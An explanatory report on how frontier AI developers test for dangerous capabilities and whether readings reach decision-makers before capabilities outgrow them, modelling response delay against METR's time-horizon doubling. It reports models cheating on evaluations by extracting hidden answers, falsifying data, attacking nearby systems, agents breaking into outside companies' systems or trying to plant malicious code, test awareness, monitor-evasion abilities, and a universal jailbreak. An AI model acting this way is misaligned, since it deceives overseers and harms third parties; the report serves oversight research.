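# Whether AI risk indicators can keep pace with training runs and rapid model releases

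## What a risk indicator is and who is meant to act on it

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies that develop the most capable AI models test those models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network or helping a novice make a biological weapon. Such a result is a risk indicator, a measurable stand-in for the level of a risk that nobody can observe directly. When the indicator reaches a set level, the company should respond, perhaps by tightening its security or holding back the model.

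Other industries have managed risk in this way for decades. Besides the usual problems, AI developers have one of timing. A model changes while the company trains it, a new version can go into public use within weeks of the last, and the board of directors usually meets only a few times a year. An accurate reading can therefore arrive too late to prevent harm.

### From a tolerable risk to a required safeguard

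*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by people at the risk-management group SaferAI, offers a useful set of definitions. It starts with risk tolerance, the amount of risk that a developer, or preferably a regulator, has decided not to exceed. Ideally, the tolerance combines a probability, a severity and a period of time. The US aviation regulator, for example, accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. In early 2025, no AI developer had explicitly set a comparable figure.

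Nobody can directly measure the probability that a model will cause a catastrophe, so the developer has to translate its risk tolerance into things it can measure. Campos and colleagues use two kinds of indicator. A key risk indicator is a proxy for the risk, such as a model's score on a set of tasks. A key control indicator is a proxy for how well a safeguard works, such as the number of times a month that users get past a model's restrictions. Each has a threshold, the level at which a stated action is due. The thresholds are paired, so if the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must meet its own. Once a developer has set the tolerance and one of the two thresholds, these determine the other. A developer that cannot meet the control threshold must pause development until it can.

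Their fictional example uses Cybench, a hacking test made up of 40 tasks from "capture the flag" competitions, in which contestants break into deliberately vulnerable systems to retrieve a hidden piece of text. If the tolerance is a less than 1% chance per year of around $500 million in economic damage, the rule might be that a model scoring 60% or more on Cybench requires "security level 3", a grade on a scale of how hard it is for outsiders to steal the model. A developer whose model reached that score would need to have level 3 security in place or stop.

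The proposed source of the 60% is a risk model, a scenario of harm that analysts break into steps, with an estimate for each. For example, experts might work out which hacking task an AI model would have to master to raise a criminal gang's odds of getting malware into a large US company by ten percentage points. The test would consist of tasks chosen this way, so a score on it would be linked to real-world risk. Campos and colleagues concede that such links remain difficult to establish.

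*Section 3*, a web summary of the hacking tests in Anthropic's published safety report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, says that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 89% of the Cybench tasks, and that both Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview solved every task that Anthropic ran. Anthropic no longer considers the test informative enough. Once every new model gets full marks, the score can't show any further rise in risk. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index describes the same pattern across the field, with models reaching top scores within months on tests that designers expected to stay hard for years. Developers therefore have to keep building new indicators, which also takes time.

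OpenAI's model Astra shows how a threshold decision works in practice. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. For hacking, the framework defines Critical without a test score. A model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a general goal.

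OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that material from the test had leaked into the training data, so its staff built a new version from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. While working on these, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In assessments led by human experts, it then broke out of a hardened browser's protective sandbox and gained full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical. In safeguard tests that try to trick a model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That refusal rate is a control indicator, though OpenAI gave no minimum for it.

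OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is looser than the Cybench rule. It fixes test score levels in advance, but mainly to help rule out that a model has reached a threshold. A high score does not prove that the model has reached it, so the company then turns to expert testing and an overall judgement. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having reached a threshold because it could not rule this out, which means precautions can begin before the slower evidence is in. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is looser still. In it, the company says it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will settle whether a model has passed a threshold. Earlier that year, Anthropic (2026) reported that ruling out a threshold for automated AI research was getting harder and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like. Readings that depend more on expert judgement are likely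 to take longer.

### When a reading is possible

Development begins with planning, when there is no model to test, but developers can still forecast performance because it tends to rise fairly predictably with the amount of computation used in training. Campos and colleagues want developers to do most of the work at this stage, including preparing the risk models, the thresholds and any security measures that take a long time to build. Only measurement and an open-ended search for unexpected dangers would then remain for the busy period before release.

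The next stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. This happens in a training run, one continuous process of fitting the model that can last from days to months. Engineers save copies of the model along the way, called checkpoints, and a test team can examine a checkpoint while the run continues. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring system grades the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer or action more likely. Checkpoints are available at this stage too. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model.

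Companies often give a finished or nearly finished model to their own staff and systems first, which is called internal deployment. They can run another check before this step. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra had to pass an evaluation of whether it behaves as its developers intend before anyone at OpenAI could use it internally. The fullest round of tests usually comes before public release. After release, real use provides data that laboratory tests can't, such as records of attempted misuse.

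Companies update models after release, often without changing the name, and can undo a bad update by restoring the earlier version, which is called a rollback. Under its governance framework, OpenAI "may from time to time" run lighter tests when it releases an updated model. A risk indicator's reading can also become outdated when the model hasn't changed, because users find better ways to prompt it or connect it to new tools. OpenAI therefore treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

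Campos and colleagues observe that an AI system can cause harm while it is still in development, whereas an aircraft becomes dangerous when it starts to fly. In 2026, AI agents taking one of OpenAI's hacking tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks to strengthen its controls. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the incident as a reason for stronger safeguards at every stage of training. Later that year, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

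### From the test team to the board

The people who first see a reading usually have the least power to act on it. A test team runs the evaluation and reports to the company's safety leads, who interpret the result and advise the executives. The executives decide what happens to the model. They answer to the board, which often has a committee that follows risk more closely than the full board can. Passing a reading up to someone with the authority to act on it is called escalation.

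Campos and colleagues would separate these roles sharply. Each risk should have an owner, a senior manager who is responsible for it and makes the decisions. A chief risk officer should advise and challenge the owners without making risk decisions, so that the adviser has no deadline of their own to protect. The board oversees management, and auditors independently check that the arrangement works. Because AI risks change quickly, they also want a clear escalation route for rapid decisions. They warn that managers at every level have an incentive to pass on good news, so top executives may see only a small part of what they need to know.

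Actual arrangements are simpler. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of safety leaders, reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. At Anthropic, specialists draft a risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what follows for the model. They send the report and their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, only after they have decided. The one exception is that the board and the trust must approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose much the same risk.

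Anthropic's executives can act without the board, so infrequent board meetings do not necessarily delay the company's first response. But infrequent meetings do limit the board's ability to catch a bad decision by those executives before its effects are hard to undo.

### What a frontier safety framework adds

The OpenAI and Anthropic documents are frontier safety frameworks, in which a developer publishes rules linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. The evaluation organisation METR introduced the idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by that December. Nine contain capability thresholds, nine cover when or how often to test, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development.

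An indicator is only a number, so a company uses a framework to decide how it will respond before it has the result, when no launch date depends on the decision. The framework also gives outsiders commitments to hold the company to. California now requires large developers to publish such a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their own rules. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to supply one to regulators.

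*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from established risk management. Anthropic came top with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The criteria were demanding, since SaferAI based them on its own 2025 proposal, and the scores rate what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do. Several of the weaknesses directly affect how quickly a company can respond. Companies hedge important actions such as pausing development with phrases like "may consider". It is also often unclear who has the final decision or a veto, in which case staff have to work that out after an alarming result arrives. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomed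 the new risk reports for improving transparency but noted that they still depend largely on the company's own account.

### What it means to keep pace

An indicator keeps pace if its reading reaches someone who can act while the action still prevents the harm. The time from a change in the real risk to an action that reduces it is the response delay, and it has three parts:

response delay = time to measure + time to report + time to act

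Any part can fail. Suppose a model becomes able to attack power grids in the second week of a training run, but the company tests only the finished model two months later. The result comes too late, however quickly everyone then acts. At another company, the test team might spot the ability within a day, but reporting fails because the result waits for a monthly meeting. Or the executives might hear at once but do nothing useful for weeks, because nobody is sure who may stop the run or because the required security does not exist yet.

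In the Astra case, reporting and the first action took days. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, described test results from "the past few days" and said the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability. OpenAI was already pausing any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security controls. It did not say when in training the ability had emerged, so the delay between emergence and measurement is unknown.

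The tolerable delay depends on the harm. The public cannot misuse a model before its release, so a company may have weeks to act on that danger. A model that could break out of its test environment, or that a foreign intelligence service might want to steal, is a danger from the day it acquires the relevant ability.

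## How far capability can move between two board meetings

A response delay of a few months matters because models change quickly. METR measures their pace with the time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would grow by a factor of about 1.8 in the three months between quarterly board meetings.

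### How fast models change

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation calculates time horizons. METR hires experienced programmers, machine-learning specialists and security experts to complete a set of tasks, and for most tasks it uses the average time of their successful attempts as the task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to task length, and the time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. In March 2025 the best public models had a horizon of about an hour. By November 2026 they reached up to 27 hours, on a new and harder set of tasks.

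The estimated doubling time depends on which years and tasks it covers. In January 2026, METR (2026) put it at 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. METR had just enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228. On the old set, the figure since 2024 was 109 days, close to the November figure of 3.6 months (about 110 days). The change of tasks alone therefore shortened the estimate by almost three weeks.

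New models also arrive quickly. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that a major release came roughly every 110 days. Some recent gaps have been shorter. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Between 3 February and 8 May 2026, METR posted its first results for seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These included OpenAI's GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, whose results METR posted within 65 days.

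METR's log is only a rough guide to the pace of releases. It records when METR measured each model, which can be well after the release. METR also skips some models for lack of staff time, and it did not measure Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. The log leaves out most updates to models already in use, which some companies plan to make very often. According to the personal blog *AGI Progress Journal*, xAI launched a public test version of Grok 4.2 in February 2026 that was meant to improve weekly. A board that meets quarterly can therefore miss one or more major releases and an unknown number of smaller updates.

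### Models that staff use first

Release dates also leave out the period of internal deployment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) charts Anthropic's public and internal models on AECI, a capability index based on benchmark scores, and dates each internal model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*, calculated the gap between the best internal model and the best public one for each day from late February to late September 2026. The internal model was ahead by about five points on average.

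*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) puts the trend on the chart at about 29 points a year, so five points represent roughly two months of progress. The lead varied a good deal. For two of the internal models, dprkay puts it at only three weeks and suspects that they were different checkpoints of models Anthropic had already released. Anthropic held Claude Mythos back for much longer, and had still not released it to the public after four months, when *Beware delaying public deployment* appeared.

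METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) describes dangers that arise before release, including theft and misuse by staff, so the response delay for these dangers also starts before release. A board that judges the pace of change by public launches has information that is about two months out of date, and at METR's doubling time, capability grows by half in two months.

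The lag may also be getting longer. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release*, more than two dozen sources described a rapidly widening gap between the power of AI and human control over it (Mills, 2026). If companies respond by keeping their strongest models in-house, release dates will become even less reliable indicators of risk.

### How often boards look

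Guidance for company directors usually assumes a quarterly cycle. *Five AI risk signals boards can't afford to miss* (Nelson, 2026), written for the Australian Institute of Company Directors, recommends quarterly reports to the board on incidents, near misses, significant model changes and high-risk uses. Most of Nelson's readers oversee companies that buy AI rather than develop it, but Nelson warns even them that AI capability is advancing faster than most oversight cycles. Three months between meetings is a reasonable working assumption for a developer's board as well, though a risk committee may meet more often.

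Gomez and colleagues consider the same problem for a company's internal auditors, who report to its board. Audits can be anything from annual to continuous, and the right frequency depends on how quickly the evidence goes out of date. Evidence about a model's abilities and refusals goes out of date fastest, because users find new ways around the restrictions and developers change the model. Evidence about logging and access controls lasts longer, and evidence about who may make which decision lasts longest. A quarterly meeting is therefore a sensible place to check that the escalation route works, but directors need to hear about an alarming test score sooner.

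### From months of delay to growth in capability

The response delay can be broken into five periods. Let T be the gap between readings, E the time a test takes, R the time needed to interpret and report the result, B the gap between board meetings and A the time needed to carry out the board's decision. In the worst case, the danger rises just after one reading and the report is ready just after a meeting. The delay is then:

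D = T + E + R + B + A

On average, the change comes halfway between two readings and the report halfway between two meetings, so T/2 and B/2 replace T and B. If a quantity doubles every d months, it grows during the delay by a factor of:

2^(D/d)

Suppose a developer takes a reading every month (T = 1 month), each round of tests takes a month (E = 1), and the report takes two weeks (R = 0.5). The board meets every three months (B = 3), and staff need a week to carry out its decision (A = 0.25). A month for testing is plausible, since METR needs at least one to two weeks for a time horizon evaluation alone. The delay is then 5.75 months at worst and 3.75 months on average.

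At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, capability grows by a factor of 3.0 over the worst delay and 2.1 over the average one. If a danger first appeared in models with a ten-hour time horizon, the company might not act on it until its models had a horizon of 30 hours.

Suppose that named executives can act without waiting for the board, so that B = 0. The worst delay falls to 2.75 months, with a growth factor of 1.7, and the average delay falls to 2.25 months, with a growth factor of 1.5. This arrangement is closer to how Anthropic works. OpenAI's response to Astra, which took days, suggests that R and A can also be very short when executives treat a result as urgent.

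Since the five periods add up, saving a month in any of them has the same effect. But some are much easier to shorten than others, and in this example the wait for the board makes up more than half of the worst delay. If the developer took readings every week instead of every month, the worst-case growth would fall only from 3.0 to 2.6. If the board met twice a year, it would rise to 5.4.

### Where an early warning has to sit

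A company that wants to act before a model reaches some limit has to set its warning threshold below that limit, to leave room for growth during the delay. As a share of the limit, the threshold is 1 divided by the factor by which capability grows during the delay. For the worst delay in the example, that is 33% of the limit if the decision waits for the board and 59% if it does not. If the limit were a time horizon of 36 hours, the thresholds would be about 12 hours and about 21 hours.

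METR's different doubling times lead to quite different levels:

| Doubling time | Growth in three months | Growth over the worst delay, with board | Early-warning level, with board | Early-warning level, without board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days (2019 to 2025) | 1.4 | 1.9 | 54% | 74% |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 1.6 | 2.5 | 40% | 64% |
| 110 days (November 2026) | 1.8 | 3.0 | 33% | 59% |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 2.0 | 3.9 | 26% | 52% |

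Even at the slowest of these rates, a company that waits for its board would have to raise the alarm at about half the limit.

A low warning level can lead a company to spend money on security, or delay its own work, earlier than it needs to. In the example, a company that set its level for the worst delay but experienced only the average one would act two months before the model reached the limit. If progress slowed, it might act much earlier than necessary, or against a danger that never came.

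Measurement error causes false alarms too. Cotra reports that METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. With a limit of 36 hours, the central estimate is at the lower warning level, but the true value could be less than half of that or nearly twice the limit. Cotra explains that METR had few very long tasks and had to estimate how long a human would take on many of them. Running the same tests more often would not fix either problem.

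Anthropic faced a decision of this kind in 2026, over how much AI was speeding up its own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in its public report in August, the company described the research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. When an estimate is this close to two and this uncertain, the company's wording can determine whether anyone takes it as a warning.

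METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR published this judgement on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July, which is slightly longer than its estimate of the doubling time. Because the catastrophic risk was still low, the threshold seems to have been low enough to allow some delay in detecting a crossing. But an outside review on this schedule would be too slow to provide the early warning.

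### Capability is only part of the risk

The formula describes growth in whatever quantity the company enters. A time horizon measures capability, so a model with a horizon three times as long is not necessarily three times as dangerous. The risk also depends on who can use the model and how well its safeguards work, and both can improve or get worse during the same months. For example, someone might find a reliable way past the model's restrictions, and no capability test would detect that.

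METR warns that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do everything a person can do in two hours. The test tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are tidier than ordinary work, with clear instructions and a definite test of success. METR has found that agents do worse on messier work.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares estimated time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about work inside their companies, using the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal figure also grew far more slowly from June to October than the usual extrapolations predict. Naam derived the estimates by converting scores on another index, so the conversion may account for some of the gap. Even so,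 if the danger is that AI takes over a company's research, Naam's figures point to a doubling time longer than 3.6 months.

The evidence is less reassuring about hacking. METR draws some of its tasks from cybersecurity, and an attempted break-in, like a test task, either works or fails. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models to improve. A developer would do well to estimate a separate doubling time for each danger it tracks, and to expect a short one for hacking.

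The scale is also uneven. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability works like a thermometer, on which each degree is the same amount of warming. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a clear example using METR data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Tasks that take a human 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily each time the length doubles. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

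GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about an hour, which means that much of the growth between them came in the easier part of the range. The best models are now well past that part, so a doubling today is probably a more consistent step in difficulty than it was then. This makes the formula somewhat more trustworthy for current models.

### Uncertain distances and changing speeds

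Analysts know the rate of growth better than they know a model's distance from any limit. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. In the worked example, an error of that size would put the worst-case growth factor between 2.7 and 3.4, which would hardly change what the company should do.

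The time horizons were much less certain. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that equals more than four months of progress. A company could shorten its response delay by three months and still be late because it had misjudged its model's capability at the start. ErnestScribbler also notes that the people who attempted the harder tasks may have been more skilled, which could bias the doubling time. This could not be tested with the available data.

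The doubling time may not stay constant either. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's conclusion that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to the research. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Based on the published chart, dprkay suspects that the speed-up was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026 and reached 2 times only recently.

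If the doubling time did fall by half, to 1.8 months, capability would grow ninefold over the example's worst delay with the board and almost threefold without it. The early-warning levels would have to drop to 11% of the limit with the board and 35% without it. A company might have trouble justifying any expensive response to an alarm at 11%, because it would come so early. Shortening the delay would then be the only practical option.

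### When capability jumps

The formula also assumes smooth growth, but a company's capability often jumps when it finishes a new model. Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about twelve. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, it would have been about eight. Some of the difference may be noise, since the confidence interval is so wide. But dprkay sees a similar pattern in the chart of Anthropic's models and argues that Mythos Preview was a substantial jump, followed by moderately faster progress.

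A big enough jump in capability between models can pass the early warning level and the limit at once. Suppose the limit had been a horizon of ten hours, and the company had set its warning at 59% of that, or 5.9 hours, because its executives could act without the board. Opus 4.5 would have been below the warning level and Opus 4.6 above the limit, so the company would have had no warning before a model passed the limit. Opus 4.5 would already have triggered a warning set at 33%, or 3.3 hours.

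A company therefore has to allow for the largest jump it expects from one model to the next, as well as for its own delay. If that jump is a factor of 2.4, as it was here, the warning level can't be higher than about 42% of the limit, however quickly the executives act. The company could instead test each new model before anyone uses it, so that it finds a jump before most of the harm becomes possible. Even this testing can come too late for a capability that appears partway through a training run.

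Because capability moves in steps, a better testing schedule would follow changes to the model, with a reading for each important checkpoint, new internal deployment and significant update. If a model stays the same for two months, a second and third monthly test will mostly repeat the first, apart from random variation. If a new model goes to staff the day after a scheduled test, it could be in use for a month before the next one. Tests at fixed intervals would still be useful for an unchanged model, since its readings can also go out of date, but they could be less frequent.

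## Tests that finish after the model is released

A developer can catch a sudden jump in capability by testing each new model before anyone uses it, but only if the test finishes in time. The most informative tests can take weeks, but developers often give outside testers a few days. Some results therefore arrive after release, and others apply to an earlier version of the model.

### Why the tests take so long

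Before a test can begin, someone has to build the tasks. Developers can do this in advance, but they have to build new tasks when models begin to get full marks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with Astra on 3 September, names two hacking tests that the company had retired for this reason. It also introduces three biology tests based on unpublished laboratory data, which Astra could not have seen in training. For one of them, researchers had spent 30 days tracking the evolution of a virus that infects bacteria.

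Testers also need to know what a score means, which usually involves comparing the model with people. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, recruited 36 virologists to answer the questions in one of its tests. OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts before it set provisional thresholds for its new tests.

Hard hacking tasks can be expensive as well as slow to build. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, describes a request for a harder version of a popular benchmark, built from serious, unpublished software flaws. He says EquiStamp would have to buy the flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

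Once the tasks are ready, the testers have to draw out the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. They try different prompts and tools and have to allow for refusals. One of OpenAI's tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. Astra scored 63%, below the expert level of 80% that OpenAI uses as a threshold. But it had refused many questions, and when OpenAI counted the refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90%. For some other tests, OpenAI used a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests.

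Some tests are slow because the task itself takes a long time. OpenAI asked Astra to break into a hardened browser with almost no human help, and Astra's first success took 29 hours. Trials with human participants are even slower. OpenAI uses laboratory studies to measure whether a model helps people do practical biology, and these studies can't finish before the participants' experiments do. OpenAI released Astra with a provisional biology rating that further studies of this kind might change.

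Experts may then disagree about what counts as a success. METR (2026) tested Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR estimated the time horizon at about 11 hours if attempts that involved cheating counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

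### How long outside testers get

Outside testers depend on the developer for access. Axios reported in July 2026 that some had only days to study a model, down from weeks before. Testers often share a single connection and quickly reach its usage limits, so those days may not be enough for a large test.

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the access times that developers and testers had published. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen only spot-checked it, so some entries could be wrong. The table shows a selection, plus Apollo's time on Astra from OpenAI's system card.

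| Model | Released | Outside tester | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or 3 weeks (accounts differ) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
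| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days |

These testers study different dangers, so the table does not establish that testing periods have steadily shortened. But every period in it is shorter than the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice describes as appropriate for most such tests. The Future of Life Institute (2025) similarly reported that none of the nine outside groups working with one developer had continuous access for more than three weeks.

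Longer access before release can make test results much more useful. METR first received a version of GPT-5 four weeks before release and gave OpenAI preliminary findings six days before release, which left OpenAI some time to respond. Longer access also means more work for developers' staff, who have to support the testers, and it may delay a launch.

### Tests cut short or finished late

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test its latest models, down from months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Published dates are broadly consistent with the report. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before its 2023 release, while METR had seven days to test GPT-4.5 and had access only to an earlier checkpoint.

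Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in late March 2025 and published the model card, a document that reports safety results, about three weeks later. Google said that the release was experimental and that it had already run safety tests. If so, the company had its test results in time, but outsiders could not check those results while people were already using the model.

Testing can also continue openly after a model's release. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, but its outside testers worked on versions of the model from March until late June.

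In February 2026, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. It had received a first checkpoint 12 days before the launch and a second one two days later, and it expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop. Anthropic released the model without those experiments. The company had acknowledged the problem the previous autumn, when it described its arrangement with testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice".

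For GPT-5.5 that April, the missing result concerned the safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way past a model's restrictions that works on many different requests. According to The Decoder, the jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify the final version because of a configuration problem. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports OpenAI's reply that its own outside testers had confirmed that the launch version blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks.

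That answer may be correct, but the most independent tester had checked only the version that failed. Results from an earlier checkpoint are usually a better guide to what a model can do than to how well its safeguards work, because developers often change the safeguards until just before release.

*Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the institute had no access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. A few weeks earlier, the institute had reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in its hacking tests, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. In one case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developer's hacking safeguards. Anthropic accepted that failures in both security controls and model behaviour had contributed,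 and paused some outside hacking tests.

Ticong found no public explanation for the decision on Mythos 5.1. The British government said the institute still worked closely with Anthropic. METR did test Claude Fable 5.1, which uses the same underlying model, and Anthropic reported that METR's findings were consistent with its own low estimate of the risk from automated AI research. METR's testing did not replace the institute's work on hacking and safeguards.

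Apollo had more success with Astra but still had too little time. It tested a nearly finished version for three days and could read the model's written reasoning for two of them. In one exercise, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have behaved better than it would in ordinary use, because in 41% of samples at one setting, its reasoning mentioned that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing period, the low rates were not substantial evidence in either direction.

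The UK institute did not finish testing whether Astra could evade monitoring during long tasks. It had found that Astra had abilities that might help it do so, such as controlling what it writes in its reasoning, but had not established whether Astra could use them successfully. OpenAI disclosed this gap in the system card when it published it. On 22 September, 19 days after release, OpenAI added Astra's results on updated versions of some alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

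Testers have little power to insist on more time because developers grant most access voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers have to stay on developers' "good side". Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo, argues that the release date is the wrong deadline because a capable model with bad aims could cause harm during training or internal tests.

### The two assessments of Astra

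OpenAI had to decide how to treat Astra while the model was still in development. On 7 August, it had expert assessments and a few days of internal test results, which indicated significant advances in coding and hacking. OpenAI called these evaluations preliminary and did not describe a completed attack on a hardened system. It said only that Astra had done too well for the company to rule out the Critical level.

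By 1 September, 25 days later, OpenAI had direct evidence and said that Astra met the threshold. Some of the evidence came from the new test, which was built on recent flaws, so Astra could not have remembered the answers. The rest came mainly from attacks on a browser and an operating system, with up to 64 AI agents working on each attack in parallel. OpenAI's experts supervised the agents for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to offer ideas.

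After Astra's first successful attack on the browser, the experts found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public one. Accepting that result would have overstated what Astra had demonstrated. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. The operating-system attack took up to 12 hours. Together the runs lasted about 53 hours, so even if they all took place after 7 August, they occupied little more than two of the 25 days. Much of the delay probably came from preparation, checking and interpretation, which faster computers would not shorten by much.

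OpenAI had much stronger grounds for its conclusion in September than in August, but it still had to generalise from a small number of targets. Its definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened systems, but its own experts had tested a browser and an operating system. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra separately, reported successful attacks using unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but none against fully hardened targets.

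The safeguards also changed between the two dates. In August, OpenAI began to isolate Astra more strictly, encrypt its checkpoints and monitor all its work as an agent. It also delayed parts of the model's development and release. By September, it had tested whether Astra would attack nearby systems when given a very hard or impossible hacking task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of simulated tests, and Astra in none. OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient for release.

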